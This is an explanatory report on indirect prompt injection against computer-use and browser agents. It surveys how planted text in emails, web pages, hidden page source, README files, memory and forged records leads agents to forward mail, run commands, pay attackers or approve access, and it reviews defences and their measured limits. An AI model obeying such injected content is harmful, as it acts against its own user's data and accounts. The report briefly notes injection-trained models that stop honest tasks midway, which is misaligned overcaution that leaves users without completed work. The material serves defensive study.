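# Prompt injection against computer-use agents, and how random assignment of attacks to tasks is used to test defences

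## What computer-use agents are and what prompt injection does to them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer for a user. The user describes a task, such as filing an expense claim or tidying a calendar, in ordinary language, and the agent does it through the same windows, web pages, files and commands that a person would use. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in the text or images that the model takes in, hoping it will follow them instead of the instructions from its user or developer. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions are in material, such as a web page or an incoming email, that the agent comes across while doing a task for someone else. The attacker can do this without a password or access to the user's machine, as long as they can place text where the agent will read it.

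### The agent's loop

The model at the centre of an agent cannot move a mouse. It takes in text and images and produces text, some of it in a fixed format that an ordinary program can translate into clicks and keystrokes. That program stands between the model and the computer and passes messages back and forth. Developer guides from several companies describe much the same cycle, among them OpenAI's *Computer use* and Anthropic's *Computer use tool*:

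1. The user states a task.
2. The program sends the model the task and some view of the computer: a screenshot, the text of a web page or the contents of a file.
3. The model chooses an action, such as a click at a given point on the screen, a line of typing or a command.
4. The program carries out that action on the computer.
5. The program captures the new state of the screen, page or file and sends it to the model, which chooses again.

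Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model gives a reply that contains no further action, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In Anthropic's version the model can use 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, zooming in on small text, clicking, dragging, scrolling and pressing keys. One reply can contain several actions, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot to show the result. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends that the model write a short script for the program to run, so that one reply can contain many actions along with loops and conditions.

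These choices affect how much an agent can do before a person checks its actions. In Google's version of the loop, the program can request the user's confirmation before executing an action. Anthropic advises developers who want such a check to place it before each individual action, because a batch of actions can complete a multi-step operation in one turn.

The problem starts at step 5, when each new observation is added to the model's context, the running record of everything it has received and produced so far in the task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, sorts the contents of that record by how far they should be trusted. It treats the developer's standing instructions and the user's request as trusted, and anything the computer returns as untrusted, because the agent has no control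 over who wrote it. Conventional software can keep trusted and untrusted inputs in separate channels, but an agent holds them all in one context. Although markers show where each input begins and ends, the model processes the whole context as a single sequence, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction.

### What agents can reach, and how well they work

Commercial computer-use agents can do more than look at a screen, which makes them more useful but less safe. ChatGPT agent had a remote browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) with limited network access, and connections to outside sources such as the user's Google Drive, according to OpenAI's July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Anthropic notes that its models typically use a command line and a file editor alongside the mouse and keyboard. Many tasks also require the agent to work inside an account. Either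 the user has already logged in, or the developer has given the model a username and password. The agent then acts with the user's authority, and a mail service that receives a click on "send" has no obvious way to tell whether the account's owner or a misled agent made it. Anthropic warns that working in applications that require a login raises the risk of bad outcomes from prompt injection.

These agents have improved quickly. Leading models completed 79–83% of the tasks in the original OSWorld test, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Because that test had become too easy, XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent on it in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

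By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial-credit score of 72.6% for the model of that name, at roughly 40 minutes a job. This score is not directly comparable with the 54.8% because it comes from a later release of the test and covers only the jobs that run without internet access. The share of jobs that the model finished outright may also be much lower. OpenAI says the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, draft summaries in the user's email and install software.

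OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among its improvements. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is limited evidence about operating a screen, because only 34% of the test's public tasks list graphical software as the main tool.

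One job from *OSWorld 2.0* shows why an agent cannot protect itself by ignoring what it reads. The agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a guide in a PDF, collects receipts from an email account, matches them to charges on a bank's website and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what the claim should contain. The agent has to act on that email to do the job well, but an attacker's message would arrive in the same inbox.

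### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Someone using a company's chatbot might try to make it abandon its intended purpose or reveal the developer's hidden instructions. These attacks mostly harm the developer.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that earlier work had assumed the malicious instructions came from the user. They pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or documents for its model, anyone who can write to those sources can also give the model instructions, and they argued that processing such material is comparable to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. Much of what they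 expected of more autonomous systems was conjecture, since few such systems existed in early 2023, but the idea has held up well. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues gathered up to October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses another term, "agent hijacking". Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines this as an indirect injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

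Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though the two are often confused. A jailbreaker tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse whoever asks, typically by describing an imaginary situation in which the model has no restrictions. Prompt injection makes the model follow the wrong person's instructions, and the action itself can be ordinary, such as forwarding an email. A model that refused every dangerous request would still forward the email if it treated a stranger's words as the user's.

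Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap somewhat. An attacker can use jailbreaking tricks inside planted text, and Greshake and colleagues listed getting round content restrictions as one use of direct injection. But Wang and colleagues left jailbreaking papers out of their survey, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the two. A good score against jailbreaks is therefore little guide to how a model handles injections.

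### From a planted sentence to a forwarded email

Greshake and colleagues had already described a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions and follows them by looking up personal data and sending emails.

A user asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread email. The agent has a browser with the user's mailbox already open. One of the unread messages, from an unknown sender, looks like a routine delivery notice. Below the delivery details, the sender has added a few lines asking any AI assistant handling the mailbox to forward the user's recent messages to an outside address.

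The agent opens the messages one by one. When it reaches the delivery notice, the program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, as it did for the earlier messages. The added lines are now in the model's context, along with the user's request. If the attack fails, the model treats them as part of the email's content, perhaps mentions them in the summary, and asks to open the next message. If the attack works, the model's next action is a click on "forward". The program carries out this click as it would any other. The next screenshot shows an empty address field, the model types in the outside address, and a few rounds later the messages have been forwarded. The agent then returns to the inbox and finishes the summary.

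The attacker did not exploit a bug in the mail service, and each click was one the user could have made. The user still gets the summary they asked for, so they may have no reason to check the "sent" folder.

The harm depends mainly on what the agent has access to. The same agent could at worst have written a misleading summary if it had been unable to send mail, but it could do far more damage with a command line. In its own experiments, CAISI gave an agent command-line access to a machine standing in for the user's computer. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, which would let the attacker run any code on the user's computer. Greshake and colleagues also noted that an assistant that can both read and send email could pass the planted instructions on to other people's assistants, much as a computer worm spreads.

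Developers warn their customers about prompt injection. Anthropic says its Claude models sometimes follow commands found in content "even when they conflict with your instructions", although it has trained the models to resist such commands and added software that scans screenshots for them. OpenAI also warns, "Page content can influence the model." Both companies advise customers to isolate the agent from sensitive data.

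### The terms that testers use

Testers measure how often such an attack works by staging it many times in a controlled environment and counting how often it succeeds. The user task is the legitimate job, here summarizing the inbox. The injection is the planted text or image, and the attacker goal is the action it is meant to cause, here forwarding messages. CAISI calls the attacker goal the "injection task".

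A clean run is a user task the agent does with no injection present, and an attacked run is one with an injection somewhere in the material. Testers need both, partly because agents can do harm without any attacker. In *OSWorld 2.0*, which contained no planted injections, an agent asked to publish a code project also published a secret access key from one of the files. A tester who looked only at attacked runs could easily mistake a leak like that for the effect of an injection.

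The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker goal:

attack success rate = attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker goal ÷ all attacked runs

CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, against five attacker goals. These ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57%. This figure comes from one model, now two years old, and one set of attacks, so it should not be taken as the rate for agents in general.

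The injection rate is something else. It is the share of tasks in a test that carry an injection, and the tester fixes it before the agent has done anything:

injection rate = tasks that carry an injection ÷ all tasks in the test

Suppose a tester prepares 200 inbox tasks, plants an injection in 50 of them and runs each task once. The injection rate is 25%. If the agent forwards the messages in 6 of the 50 attacked runs, the attack success rate is 12%. Dividing the 6 successes by all 200 runs gives 3%, which understates the attack success rate by a factor of four because 150 of those runs contained no injection.

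Press reports may say "injection rate" when they mean the attack success rate. In this report, the tester sets the injection rate, and the attack success rate is the result. A news story that gives a model an "injection rate" of 12% is almost certainly reporting its attack success rate, because an injection rate describes a test rather than a model.

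## How injected instructions reach an agent through screens, web pages and files

An attacker must put instructions somewhere the agent will later read them. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) lists public comments, product reviews, forum posts, advertisements, emails and shared documents as possible places. What an attack can do depends largely on the developer's choice of what view of the computer to give the model and where to run the agent.

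Some agents send the model a screenshot, some send text taken from the page's code, and some send both. An agent that uses only screenshots cannot read text hidden in the code, and one that uses only code may miss words inside an image. An agent that uses both understands more pages, but an attacker also has more ways to reach it.

What an attacker can do through an agent depends partly on where it runs. An agent installed as a browser extension works inside the user's browser, with its open tabs and logged-in accounts. If the user once let a video-call site use the camera, an injection could make the agent join a call with the camera on. Other agents open a fresh browser on the user's machine, which starts without logins but can still reach local files. An agent on a remote machine starts without the user's logins and can't reach their local files, although some remote services save the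 user's logins for later sessions.

### The visible page

Anyone who can post a comment or buy an advertisement can put words on the agent's screen. The agent receives them in the same screenshot or page text as the site's own content. Shapira and colleagues tested this on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They disguised their injections as helpful guidance for the agent's task and did not openly order it to drop the task. They tested nine kinds of harm, from leaking passwords to posting in the user's name, and reported success rates of 80–100%. The agents date from 2025 and the researchers fitted the wording to the task, so these figures show what a careful attacker could do at the time and are a poor guide to how often a typical injection works.

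A person watching the screen would often spot an injection like this, but people delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch. The agent may also read parts of a page that its user has not scrolled to. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026, and all seven agents did this.

### Text in the page source

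A browser builds a web page from code, which can contain text that never appears on the screen. This text can include programmers' comments, descriptive labels for search engines, and paragraphs styled to be invisible. The server also sends headers, short lines of technical information, with the page. The site's operator usually controls these places. Someone who can only post a review usually cannot write a header, but an attacker can always set up their own site.

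Hidden text is harmless unless the program that runs the agent passes it to the model. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read hidden page elements, and the other five browsers did not. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* also points out that a program that receives a header but never shows it to the model is not exposed through that header. A hidden injection that reaches the model can do the same damage as a visible one, and a user looking at the same page cannot see it.

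### Pop-ups, messages and shared documents

Whoever runs a web page or buys space on it can put instructions in a pop-up. Anyone who knows the user's address can send instructions in an email, and anyone with editing rights can add them to a shared document. The agent often reads this material while logged in to the user's account, so a successful attacker can use it to read and send whatever the user could.

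In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how well such attacks work when the instructions are plainly visible on the screen. They built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a Messenger chat and an email client, and prepared 306 test cases. The injection appeared as a pop-up on the first three platforms and as an ordinary message in the chat and email. In about a quarter of the cases, the attack was meant to cause an unauthorised action, such as changing a file. In a fifth it was meant to leak private information, and in the rest it was meant to do both.

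Browser-only agents faced 87 of the cases. Computer-use agents, which could also run commands and handle files on the machine, faced the rest, about 219. Three language models judged from the record of each run whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal and whether it had achieved it. Their majority verdicts matched human judgements 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completed attacks. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

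| Agent type and model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Browser only, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser only, five other models | 73.7–96.5% | 75.4–86.0% | 49.1–96.5% | 53.3–76.7% | 30.0–50.0% |

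These results are for agents from 2025. The newest model tested, GPT-5, came out that August, and several others were older, so the rates don't necessarily describe current products.

Cao and colleagues credit the computer-use agents' lower rates to Anthropic's training and to an extra layer of protection in its software. That probably explains some of the gap on the three pop-up platforms, where the same model, Sonnet 3.7, did far worse in the browser-only software. But on Messenger, Sonnet 3.7 did worse as a computer-use agent. The two types of agent also faced different cases, and only about 23 cases came from Messenger. The table is therefore weak evidence that either type of agent is safer in general.

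As a computer-use agent, Sonnet 3.5 obeyed nearly half of the emails but almost none of the pop-ups on the imitation BBC site. It recognised the attack in 66.5% of the pop-up cases, whereas on the email platform neither Sonnet model did so in more than 16% of cases. A pop-up that asks someone reading the news to open local files looks out of place, but an email asking for something to be sent looks like most other emails.

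An agent seems more likely to follow an injected instruction when the requested action resembles the work it is already doing. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's goal in 97% of cases when the user's task was to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the task was to summarise them.

### Files, code repositories and saved memory

Agents that write software spend much of their time reading files that other people wrote. On a public project, any registered user can usually comment on a reported bug or propose a change to the code, and the agent reads these contributions along with the project's own files. These agents often have access to a command line, so a successful attacker may be able to run programs on the user's machine.

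Some agents also keep notes in memory files, which they read at the start of later sessions. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, at the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, found in July 2026 that an injection planted in these files can affect both the current session and future ones. By then, the user may have long since closed the web page or document it came from.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested whether an agent responds the same way to an injection in each of these places. They assembled 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 36 places where an injection could go, and moved the same injected text from place to place. They counted only the runs in which the agent had read the injection, so that unopened files would not lower the attack success rate.

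An agent running on GPT-5.4 obeyed injected instructions 2.6 times as often when they appeared in a project's README or TODO files, where developers leave notes for each other, as when they appeared in code or data files. For the most successful attacker goal, a form of reconnaissance, the rate was 86% in README files, 61% in TODO files, 30% in data files and 19% in code files. Two of the seven coding goals, one of them deleting files, never succeeded.

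A README exists to tell people how to work with a project, so it makes sense that an agent gives more weight to instructions there. But the test may exaggerate the difference, because each coding task began by telling the agent to look over the project, including its documentation, which could have led it to give those files more weight than it otherwise would.

How well an injection works in a given place also varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, so an injection there would rarely reach it. In the tool-use tasks, it was more easily misled by calendar entries and shared documents, while the older GPT-4o was more easily misled by web pages, local files and reviews. A tester who plants every injection in the same kind of place could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

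Injections at the end of a document succeeded most often in all three domains, though the difference was negligible in coding tasks. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed 51.2% of injections at the end and 39.5% at the start. GPT-5.4 seldom followed injections in the office tasks, but its rate was 5.7% at the end and 2.3% at the start. In the coding tasks, its rates were 13.0% and 12.6%.

### Early and late injections

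An agent may read dozens of pages and files in one task, and any of them could contain the injection. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested how the injection's position affects its success, using 20 short scenarios on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A tool call is a single request by the model, such as looking up a calendar or opening a file. When the injection was in the result of the first tool call, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs. The rate fell to 20% at the second call, 10% at the third and zero at the fourth and fifth.

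Most of this fall occurred because the agent had often finished the job before it reached the injection. When the injection was at the second call, 13 of the 20 runs ended before reaching it. None of the scenarios needed more than three calls, so the zeros at the fourth and fifth calls are very weak evidence that the agent resisted. Among the runs that did reach the injection, the agent obeyed in 12 of 18 at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Obedience may really have declined, but there were too few runs to tell. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed at any depth, partly because it often answered without making any tool calls.

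Guo and colleagues ran 1,440 tests covering every order in which an agent could read four office applications. Counting only injections the agent had read, they found that order hardly affected the success rate. In *VPI-Bench*, the older of the two Sonnet models obeyed late emails more often than early ones, while the newer model did the reverse.

A late injection is therefore less dangerous mainly when the agent stops before reaching it. Agents on hour-long jobs will read more and stop later, which removes some of this accidental protection. Longer tasks may be harder to attack for another reason, since Guo and colleagues found shorter tasks easier to attack, but an agent can't be relied on to grow more suspicious as it works.

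### False data instead of false instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to apply whatever fix the project's maintainer recommended in the comments. If an attacker can make their own comment look like the maintainer's, the agent will apply the attacker's fix while trying to follow the user's request.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed that attackers can exploit the way agents in real products receive records. An email, for example, reaches the model as a block of text with parts labelled as sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, so the agent has reason to trust it, but the person writing the email controls the body. Ordinary software separates the parts using exact punctuation rules, whereas a language model infers the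 boundaries from how the text looks and can be wrong. An attacker can therefore write a body that looks like another record with a trusted name on it.

They demonstrated three versions:

- A product review misled web agents about which button was which, so that an agent trying to load more reviews could press "Buy Now".
- A comment on a bug report appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and coding agents ran the command it recommended.
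- The description of a proposed code change contained what looked like the record of a completed check, and coding agents accepted the change without reading the real code.

The first attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. ChatGPT Atlas resisted it by giving each button a random label that an attacker cannot predict. The other two attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Several agents asked the user for permission before acting, but this did not help much because Claude in Chrome did not identify which button it was about to press, and the coding agents justified their requests with the same false information that had misled them.

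Choi and colleagues then compared false data with ordinary injected instructions. They tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, which simulates email, banking, travel, file-storage and chat tools. The 935 instruction attacks almost always failed, succeeding 0–0.7% of the time depending on the defence. The 108 data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence, and 22.2–50.0% of the time under every defence but one. One detector flagged about a third of the instruction attacks but none of the data attacks, because these contained no suspicious command.

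The exception was the strictest setting of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. It stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its user tasks in clean runs, compared with 86.5% without added defences.

The near-zero figure for instructions warrants some caution because these attacks came with AgentDojo, from 2024, and developers have had plenty of time to train models against similar wording. Guo and colleagues found that three standard attack templates never worked on GPT-5.4, while text from a model they had trained to write injections worked in a third of 30 test cases. GPT-5.2 probably resists familiar instructions much better than new ones. The data attacks were also new, so the gap between the two kinds may narrow as developers train against them.

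Plain falsehoods can also work without imitating a record. Several agents keep a chat history of what they have read and draw on it later. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank site, leaves, and later asks the agent for the bank's phone number. The agent could then give the number from the fake site. They did not carry out this attack, but they found agents combining facts from unrelated pages in this way.

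### From one website to another

For about 30 years, browsers have kept sites apart to limit the damage a malicious one can do. Under the same-origin policy, code on one site cannot read or change the pages of another. An agent that reads one site and acts on another can undo this separation.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built harmless test pages and asked seven browser agents about them. The agents were Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with CoPilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. Four could read a page from one site embedded in a page from another: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Web pages often embed advertisements this way. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

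On Atlas, the researchers showed that an outer page could steal content from a page embedded in it, and that an embedded page could steal content from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying in practice, because sites with private information often refuse to let other sites embed them but may still carry embedded advertisements.

The study is better evidence about what an injection could reach than about how often one would succeed. The researchers tested whether the agents would act on text in a page by telling them to follow the page's instructions, which a real victim is unlikely to do. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused, although a more skilful injection might have worked. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington,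 where both researchers work.

If the model's ability to resist injections is the only thing separating two sites, each successful injection exposes every site the agent can open. Firefox AI Mode avoided this problem by giving its agent only the text of the current page when the user clicks a button, and no way to act on the page. It was also the least capable agent in the study.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports working data-theft attacks on unnamed products. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that agentic browsers frequently carry data between sites even when nobody is attacking them. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on one site led browser agents to a permission screen on another, where they approved access not mentioned in the user's task.

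### Injections on the public web

Researchers planted all the injections described so far. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections planted by other people. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They then removed tutorials, news stories and other pages that only discussed prompt injection, which left fewer than half of the matches.

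That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about eight pages in every million) across 285 hosts. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves. Comments and other contributions from ordinary users accounted for 1.8%, although most laboratory attacks rely on that channel.

Few of the injections looked like attempts to steal from an agent's user. The researchers added 3,312 examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted the combined set of 15,387 by purpose, counting some examples more than once. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

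These injected instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four formats and asked the models to summarise the page. The smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Rates were lower when the page's structure was intact. However, about a quarter of the trials with raw server responses ended in an error, according to trackr.live, so some of that apparent resistance was failure to finish the task. The models had no accounts or tools to misuse.

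Khodayari and colleagues, quoted on trackr.live, call their count a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses injections in unfamiliar wording, and many in languages other than English. It would also miss most false data, and probably the helpful-sounding guidance that Shapira and colleagues used. Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login, so the study provides almost no evidence about inboxes, shared documents, private repositories or company chat.

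Agents follow search results, and attackers can push a page up the rankings, so the share of pages that contain an injection does not give the chance that an agent will meet one. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found two live campaigns that manipulated rankings this way. One used a fake software documentation page aimed at coding agents. The page listed a $3 licence key as required to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page in a sandbox with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

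The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site to agents as the authoritative one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site, none was fooled.

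## Why injected instructions are hard to block, defence by defence

An agent keeps its user's request and untrusted content in one context, so the model can't reliably tell which instructions the user authorised. Well-written software stops an attacker from forging the markers that label each input with a role, such as "user" or "tool", but nothing outside the model makes it respect those labels. The model has only learned in training to give some roles more weight than others, and an attacker can write text that it obeys because the text imitates a trusted role or sounds official.

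Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of privilege isolation. When an operating system denies a program access to protected files, rewording the request makes no difference. But rewording an injected instruction can change whether a language model follows it, so an attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

Better labels would not be enough, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password. To finish, the agent must fetch and enter a verification code, a step it learns about along the way. But it must ignore an instruction, found in the same kind of place, to send the code to a stranger.

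### Tasks that leave decisions to the content

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted user tasks by how much the user leaves for the content to decide:

- In a fully specified task, the request gives the action and all its details, such as the new address for an account.
- In a task with a parameter left open, the request names the action but the agent has to look up a detail, such as the amount and payee on a bill.
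- In a task with the action left open, the agent has to find out what to do, for example by working through a to-do list on a web page.

The study tested ten defences on agents running on several models, using AgentDojo and the more open-ended AgentDyn. These agents call tools by name and do not operate a screen, so the results are only indirect evidence about computer-use agents. Each defence faced AgentDojo's standard injection and an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises based on earlier results. In this case, another model rewrote the injection over six rounds, given only each version's success rate.

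With no defence, the standard injection succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of attacked runs when the task left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two grades of task. The pattern was the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instruction injected into a to-do list looks like any other item, but an agent told only to update an address has no reason to pay anyone.

The defences differed most on tasks with the action left open. Three filters that screen incoming text had nearly stopped the standard injection on fully specified tasks. But under the adaptive attack, with any of the three in place, GPT-4o-mini still obeyed in 46–54% of attacked runs with the action open. Three systems that restrict what the agent may do, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (the last designed by several of the same researchers), kept the attack success rate at or below 11% on every grade. Progent and DRIFT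 did so partly because they allow the agent only to read on many tasks with the action left open. This blocks the attacker's item on the to-do list, but it can also block the legitimate items.

Similarly, when Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that depend on what the agent reads, none combined strong, explainable security with a high completion rate and little delay. Some had done well in earlier tests by suppressing the content the agent reads, which works only when the agent can do the task without it.

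### Warnings and reminders in the prompt

The easiest defence is to warn the model not to follow instructions in web pages or files. A developer can put this warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task. Two variants change how the content is presented. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can detect where it begins and ends. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user.

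Results vary greatly between models. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, note that early work reported that spotlighting cut attack success on GPT models from above 50% to below 2%, against a fixed set of attacks. Dhouib and colleagues found no such benefit on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google. In AgentDojo, attacks on it succeeded 39.5% of the time with no defence, 43.9% with spotlighting and 34.1% with sandwiching. In AgentDyn, both methods did slightly worse than no defence. In Aljumaily and colleagues' own experiments, a plain warning reduced obedience to injected instructions from 86% to 55% on one small Qwen model, but only from 67% to 65% on a smaller one.

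Reminders can also make a model worse at legitimate tasks. In a tool-use test without any attacks, sandwiching reduced Gemma's score from 57 to 33.

A warning is only more text in the context, so its effect on the model depends partly on what the attacker wrote. Developers writing a warning also can't specify in advance which instructions in the content will be legitimate. Warnings take almost no effort to add, so developers may as well use them, but there is little evidence that they are enough on their own.

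### Training the model to ignore injections

Developers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions. They usually take an ordinary exercise, such as a question about a passage of text, and insert a second instruction into the passage. They then pair a good response, which answers the user, with a bad one, which obeys the inserted instruction. A standard technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely.

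Meta-SecAlign, a leading open recipe of this kind, does well against fixed attacks but badly against adaptive ones. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. AgentDojo's standard injection then succeeded 2.2% of the time, while an adaptive attacker allowed up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 78.8% of cases.

They traced this weakness to two features of the training. One is its reference point. DPO compares the new model with the original one, so that the new model doesn't drift so far that it loses other abilities. For each exercise, it minimises

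loss = −log σ(β × (G − B))

G = log [π(good | injected text) ÷ π₀(good | injected text)]

B = log [π(bad | injected text) ÷ π₀(bad | injected text)]

Here π(good | injected text) is the probability that the new model gives the good response after reading the passage containing the injection, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The loss falls as G rises and B falls.

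The original model obeys injections, so comparing the new model with it on injected text holds the new model close to the behaviour the trainer wants to remove. SecPO replaces "injected text" with "clean text" in the two π₀ terms. The trainer has the clean text because they inserted the injection themselves. To reach the same loss, the new model must now undo the injection's whole effect on the original model. Training also gives more weight to the exercises where the injection had swayed the original model most.

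The other weakness was that the training attacks were too easy. SecPO uses adversarial training, which means training the model on strong attacks. For each training example, an attacker model generates eight injections, a judge model scores how well they work, and the attacker tries again. After 30 rounds, SecPO keeps the best of the 240 injections. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen model.

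With both changes, the attacker with 800 attempts succeeded in 8.8% of the AgentDojo cases, and the model completed about as many user tasks in runs without attacks as it had before training. In a separate test, stronger training attacks reduced the attacker's success from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new reference point reduced it further to 13.3%. The AgentDojo runs also used sandwiching for both the defended and undefended models, so the 8.8% reflects the combined effect of training and this reminder.

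Agents that read the screen need protection against instructions in images as well as in text. SecPO's training used only text, yet an attacker who wrote instructions onto images failed in every case, even with 1,600 attempts. The attacks succeeded against the undefended and Meta-SecAlign versions in 77–100% of cases. This result is encouraging, but the attacker altered document images, which are simpler than a live desktop with several windows open.

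Chen and colleagues also found that most of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's goal as a step the user's task required, rather than telling the model to abandon the task. In one case, the user asked the model to repair a Python installation, and the model read in a README file that passing the tests also required a new helper program with weak encryption code. The model made the repair, then wrote and ran the helper. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one test, the model also completed the user's task.

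SecPO assumes that the program labels which inputs the model should trust. A single screenshot may show the user's own document, a bank's buttons and a stranger's comment, so no simple label fits the whole image. Chen and colleagues trained the model to ignore all injected instructions. They describe it as a harder, open problem to have the model follow an instruction in the content only when it is consistent with the user's request.

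Dhouib and colleagues, who worked on that harder goal, found that models trained to resist injections sometimes stop partway through honest tasks. In the password example, the trained model asked the user for the verification code, although it could have fetched the code itself and had instructions to finish without help. They attribute this to training that repeatedly penalises a model for acting on instructions in tool results and seldom rewards it for doing so, which teaches the model to use the results as information but distrust any instructions in them.

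Their method, RAISED, has the model produce its own lessons:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small simulated tasks, many of which it can finish only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result.
2. The frozen copy solves the tasks, and a program checks the solutions.
3. The frozen copy writes injections for some of the tool results, without seeing the user's request.
4. A second copy reads either the clean or the injected version. Training adjusts it to predict each next word with the same probabilities that the frozen copy gave on the clean version.

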